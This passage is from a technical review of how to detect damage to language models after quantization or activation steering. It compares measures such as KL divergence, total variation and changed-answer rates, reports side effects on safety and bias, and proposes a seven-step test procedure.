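For models close to the original, KL divergence still correlated with the number of changed answers (0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral), but only weakly and inconsistently with the share that were improvements. KL divergence therefore indicates how far a model has diverged from the original, but whether it has degraded depends on $f$.

Technical details also matter when the divergence is small. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard KL function in PyTorch, a common software library, was least reliable for the quantized models closest to the original. Felicio recommends another measure, total variation, for comparisons between different texts or models:

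$$TV = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|,$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the two models' probabilities for token $i$. It is 0.10 when two candidates move from 55% and 45% to 45% and 55%, and 0.08 when they move from 98% and 2% to 90% and 10%. KL divergence ranks these two cases the other way round, although only the first changes the greedy choice. Across 802 altered copies of 19 models, the share of flipped tokens was typically 1.05 times the total variation. On GSM8K solutions, a few tokens carry most of the KL divergence, so the same average there means fewer flips than it does on ordinary text. Neither measure gives the cost of a flip in accuracy.

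**The share of answers that change** is easier to interpret. Dutta and colleagues found that it had a rank correlation of 0.98 with KL divergence on MMLU, and they propose it as a check on models whose accuracy looks stable. They also explain that gains and losses often cancel because models tend to be less sure of their wrong answers, so those change more readily. After one kind of 4-bit quantization, Llama-2-70B changed 5% of its right answers on MMLU and 13% of its wrong ones, and some of the changed wrong answers became right.

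As a sign of degradation, however, this share is unreliable. Kübler and colleagues tested several versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

| Version | Answers that changed | Change in accuracy, points | Probability of such a fall by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| Same model, other type of chip | 2.7% | +0.14 | 0.92 |
| 8-bit weights and activations | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
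| 8-bit cache and attention | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | Practically zero |

The two 8-bit versions changed almost the same share of answers, but only one of them got worse.

Measuring chain length requires no extra testing once a model has written its answers. But in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, longer chains were only loosely linked to lost accuracy. On MATH-500, 3-bit AWQ more than quadrupled the length of the smallest model's chains, while 3-bit GPTQ lengthened them only from 5,200 to 6,800 tokens but still lowered accuracy by 14 points.

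Rounding differences also affect output length. In the 7B reasoning model that Yuan and colleagues tested, the standard deviation of length on MATH-500 was about 2,800 tokens per problem. If these variations are independent across problems, the average over 500 problems has a standard deviation of only about 120 tokens, so even the GPTQ increase would be detectable. Safety training on short refusals may shorten reasoning chains, so a tester should treat a change in either direction as a warning.

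**First-token arithmetic** needs one short computation per problem, and software can generate the problems. If 5% of answers changed, it would take about 2,100 problems to detect the 1.2-point drop estimated earlier for 4-bit Llama. Recording the probability of the right answer when a single token decides it, as Miller advises, would reduce the noise further. This test detects damage to calculation, but not cases where a model calculates correctly and then abandons its answer.

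**The signal-to-noise ratio** compares the size of the original activations with that of the error. Zhou and colleagues found that it ordered the losses correctly for 98% of model pairs that differed only in the number of bits, and for 87–89% of pairs that differed only in quantization method. The first comparison is fairly easy, since it includes pairs as far apart as 8 and 2 bits. For steering, the ratio would be hard to interpret because the "error" includes the intended change.

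### What a multi-step score leaves out

Von Rad and colleagues found that a compressed model can keep its mathematical ability and still become less safe or less fair. In one 8-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, fell from 79% to 57%, while accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 fell by 4 and 6 points.

Steering also has side effects of this kind. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered three models toward about 50 behaviours each and had another model score the results on 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviours showed a side effect. Some side effects were asymmetric. Steering one model toward thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. A mathematics score would reveal little of this. Ong and colleagues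 could forecast the direction of the main side effects in 68–78% of cases using activations from the unsteered model. A common shortcut, checking that a vector is nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, did not identify vectors that would leave refusal behaviour intact.

About 64% of the variation in these side effects lay along one axis, from elaborate answers to terse ones. This is also a problem for multi-step tests, since a steered model might lose points on long problems simply because it writes out fewer steps.

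Software faults can also look like damage. When Kübler and colleagues tested a 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B, accuracy fell from 57% to 18%. Spot checks with other software showed a much smaller loss, so they suspect a bug in the program that ran the model. They also left out a mathematics test for the 70B models because the scoring program misread the answers and gave even the original model a score near zero.

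Even a real drop in a test score doesn't show what the intervention damaged. Weaker arithmetic, poor planning, endless rechecking and reasoning that stops too early can all lower the score by the same amount, and each has a different remedy. A test can also lose its value as a warning once engineers start to protect the ability it measures, as R²MU does with mathematical reasoning.

### A proposed test procedure

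The following procedure is a proposal drawn from this evidence, and it is untested as a whole.

1. **Build matched tests.** Generate about 1,000 chained problems with answers that a model cannot guess, half of them without numbers. Choose lengths at which the original model succeeds 40–70% of the time. Add the same operations as single steps, and a set of single-fact questions that the original model answers about as often as the chained problems. Keep all of these out of the data used for the intervention.
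2. **Measure the ordinary variation.** Run the original model again with a different batch size or type of chip. If this sets off the alarm, the test is too noisy to use.
3. **Screen for large changes.** Compute total variation on the original model's own solutions, using 32-bit arithmetic for the final scores, and check the single steps. Reject versions that are clearly damaged, but do not approve a version because these numbers look good.
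4. **Compare the chained answers in pairs.** Run each model three times at its normal temperature, with a generous length limit. Use new runs of the original model, since the runs that served to select the problems can bias the comparison. Raise an alarm if the average fall exceeds 1.64 paired standard errors, and confirm it on fresh problems. At 2,000 tokens per answer, the first comparison takes about 12 million tokens.
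5. **Look for the cause of a confirmed fall.** Count refusals, answers cut off by the limit and answers that the scoring program could not read. Then give both models the same correct opening and ask for the next step, and plant an error in another opening to measure recovery. For steering, repeat the test with a random vector of the same length.
6. **Test safety, fairness and recall separately,** whatever the result on the chained problems.
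7. **Repeat everything at several strengths,** for example half, normal and double. Results from many interventions would show whether chained problems really are the first to fail, and whether an early fall predicts the later losses.
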